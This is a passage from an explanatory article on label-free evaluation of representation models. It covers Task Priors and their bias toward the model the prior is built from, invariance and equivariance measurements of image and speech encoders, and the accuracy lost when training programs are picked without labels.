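Someone choosing between the two models also needs to know how often their order would reverse. If M_A − M_B replaces M, the same formulas work for the difference between the models. A leads by 1.25 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Checking the graphs one by one shows that A fits better with probability 84%, B fits better with probability less than 1%, and they tie otherwise.

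However, treating links as independent allows graphs that no labelling can produce. A graph could join the invoice to the reminder and the reminder to the recipe but not the invoice to the recipe. In this example, about 8% of the graphs contain such a contradiction. With thousands of instances, almost every graph would contain one, so the mean and variance describe a much wider set of graphs than real classification tasks can produce.

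### Drawing tasks and testing 33 image models

Patel and Balestriero generate real labellings with a sampler that assigns a class to one instance at a time. For each class, it adds up the new instance's similarities to the instances already in that class, divides by T and takes the exponential. It then picks a class at random with probabilities proportional to the results. The sampler keeps a running sum of vectors for each class, so its running time grows only in proportion to the number of instances.

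With two classes, the sampler can put the invoice in either one. It puts the reminder in the same class with a probability of 88%, and if it does, it almost certainly puts the recipe in the other class. The chance of this sensible grouping is therefore 88%. If the recipe comes first, the chance is 95%. Under the exact distribution over labellings, it is 98%. The sampler only approximates that distribution, and its results depend on the order of the instances because it labels each one without taking later ones into account.

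Patel and Balestriero applied the method to mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, and took the prior's similarities from EfficientNet-B5, an image classifier. They drew two-class tasks with the sampler and trained linear probes for 33 models from a public library. Models with a higher average accuracy tended to vary less between tasks. This is partly expected, because a model that averages close to 100% has little room to vary.

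The mean and variance from the formulas correlated with those of the probes' accuracies, though not perfectly. One likely reason is that the theorem about linear probes uses the projection onto the span of the features, while the experiment used cosine similarities. The independent links may be another reason.

### The prior favours models like itself

EfficientNets scored best by the formulas, ahead of newer vision transformers. But the prior came from an EfficientNet, so this is only weak evidence that EfficientNets are better models. The mean is high when M and K agree on which instances are similar, which gives an advantage to models that resemble the source of the prior. In the example with three texts, taking the prior from model B would swap the two models' scores.

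An ablation by Patel and Balestriero supports this concern. When they recalculated the scores with priors from different models, a model's mean was generally higher with its own prior, though the variance did not show the same pattern. The probe results can't resolve the concern, because the probes were also trained on tasks drawn from the EfficientNet prior. Their agreement with the formulas shows that the shortcut works reasonably well for that distribution, but not that the distribution resembles the tasks people will have.

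A prior also misses any differences that the model it is built from misses. For example, a prior built from Ericsson and Gouk's colour-invariant network would treat a red flower and a grey one as alike, and so assign low probability to tasks that separate them.

An evaluator can depend less on one model by adding kernels from several, which multiplies their distributions to give a combined prior. The evaluator can also repeat the calculation with a prior from each candidate's family and check whether the order changes. Patel and Balestriero suggest a prior that needs no existing model and treats only altered copies of the same picture as similar. But someone still has to choose the alterations, and so decide which differences shouldn't matter. Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Has Your Pre-trained Model Improved?*, avoid a similarity kernel by checking how well vectors group by known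 facts, such as a film's year or genre, but this requires having those facts.

All the experiments with Task Priors used images, and Patel and Balestriero say its effectiveness for language remains to be shown. Applying it to search would be a further step, because the documents relevant to a query need not form a class. In LIMIT, for example, persons A and B can be relevant to one query, and A and C to another.

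### Invariance, equivariance and disentanglement

Another way to prepare for unknown tasks is to measure how the vectors respond to specific changes in the input. Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, measure four properties:

| Property | Meaning | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | The vector contains a factor such as brightness | Error of a small probe that predicts the factor |
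| Equivariance | The vector changes in a predictable way when the input changes | Error of a probe that predicts the size of the change from the vectors before and after, or the new vector from the old one and the size of the change |
| Invariance | The vector hardly changes when the input changes | Cosine similarity before and after |
| Disentanglement | Changing one factor doesn't disturb another | Change in a probe's error on one factor after altering the other |

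Most of these measurements need no human labels, because the evaluator makes the changes and knows their size. Speech rate is an exception, since Plachouras and colleagues calculated it from transcripts.

The extra measurements can reveal differences between models that scores on one task do not. Whisper and HuBERT, two speech models, were the two best at predicting how fast a person was speaking in LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech. But when the researchers added reverberation, Whisper's vectors stayed similar, while HuBERT's changed much more. This is a reason to test HuBERT more carefully before using it on recordings made in echoing halls.

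Low cosine similarity between HuBERT's vectors for clean and echoing recordings doesn't prove that HuBERT would do worse on echoing recordings. A probe trained on echoing recordings might learn to ignore the directions in which the echo moves the vectors. Cosine similarity can also make a model look less affected by echo than it is if its vectors all point in nearly the same direction, so an evaluator should compare it with the similarity between unrelated recordings. Identifying a room from its echo requires vectors that change with the echo.

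Good results on one property did not ensure good results on another. When a speech model predicted speech rate well, it tended to be harder to predict how its vectors would change after a change in speed. Plachouras and colleagues studied only simple changes such as hue, pitch and noise, so the results are most useful to people who already know how their inputs will change.

### When an estimate is enough

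Label-free scores are most reliable for comparing training runs of one method, and a very low effective rank is a good warning of collapse at any stage. These scores can also help shorten a long list of published models if the evaluator compares similar architectures and keeps several candidates. Task Priors can do the same for image models when different priors rank the models similarly. If the ranking depends on the prior, evaluators can't use the estimate to choose between the models.

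The final choice needs labels. *AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much accuracy can be lost without them, although it compares training programs that use few labels rather than representation models. On a collection of scenes with six labels per class, the human-designed program picked using a label-free score was 1.7 points less accurate than the best available program. On retinal images with 80 labels per class, the gap was 42.7 points.

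They then made the same choice among programs written by AI agents, using half of the available labels to pick the program instead of training on all of them. Depending on how they picked the examples to label, this raised accuracy on the retinal images by 19 to 26 points and lowered it on the scenes by one or two points. Nobody could have known from the label-free scores alone whether this would raise or lower accuracy.

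Labels matter most when the inputs are unlike those researchers used to validate the score, when the candidates come from different families, or when the label depends on a detail that most models ignore. About a hundred labelled examples from the target task are enough to catch a mistake like the one on the retinal images, but not to separate two nearly equal models.
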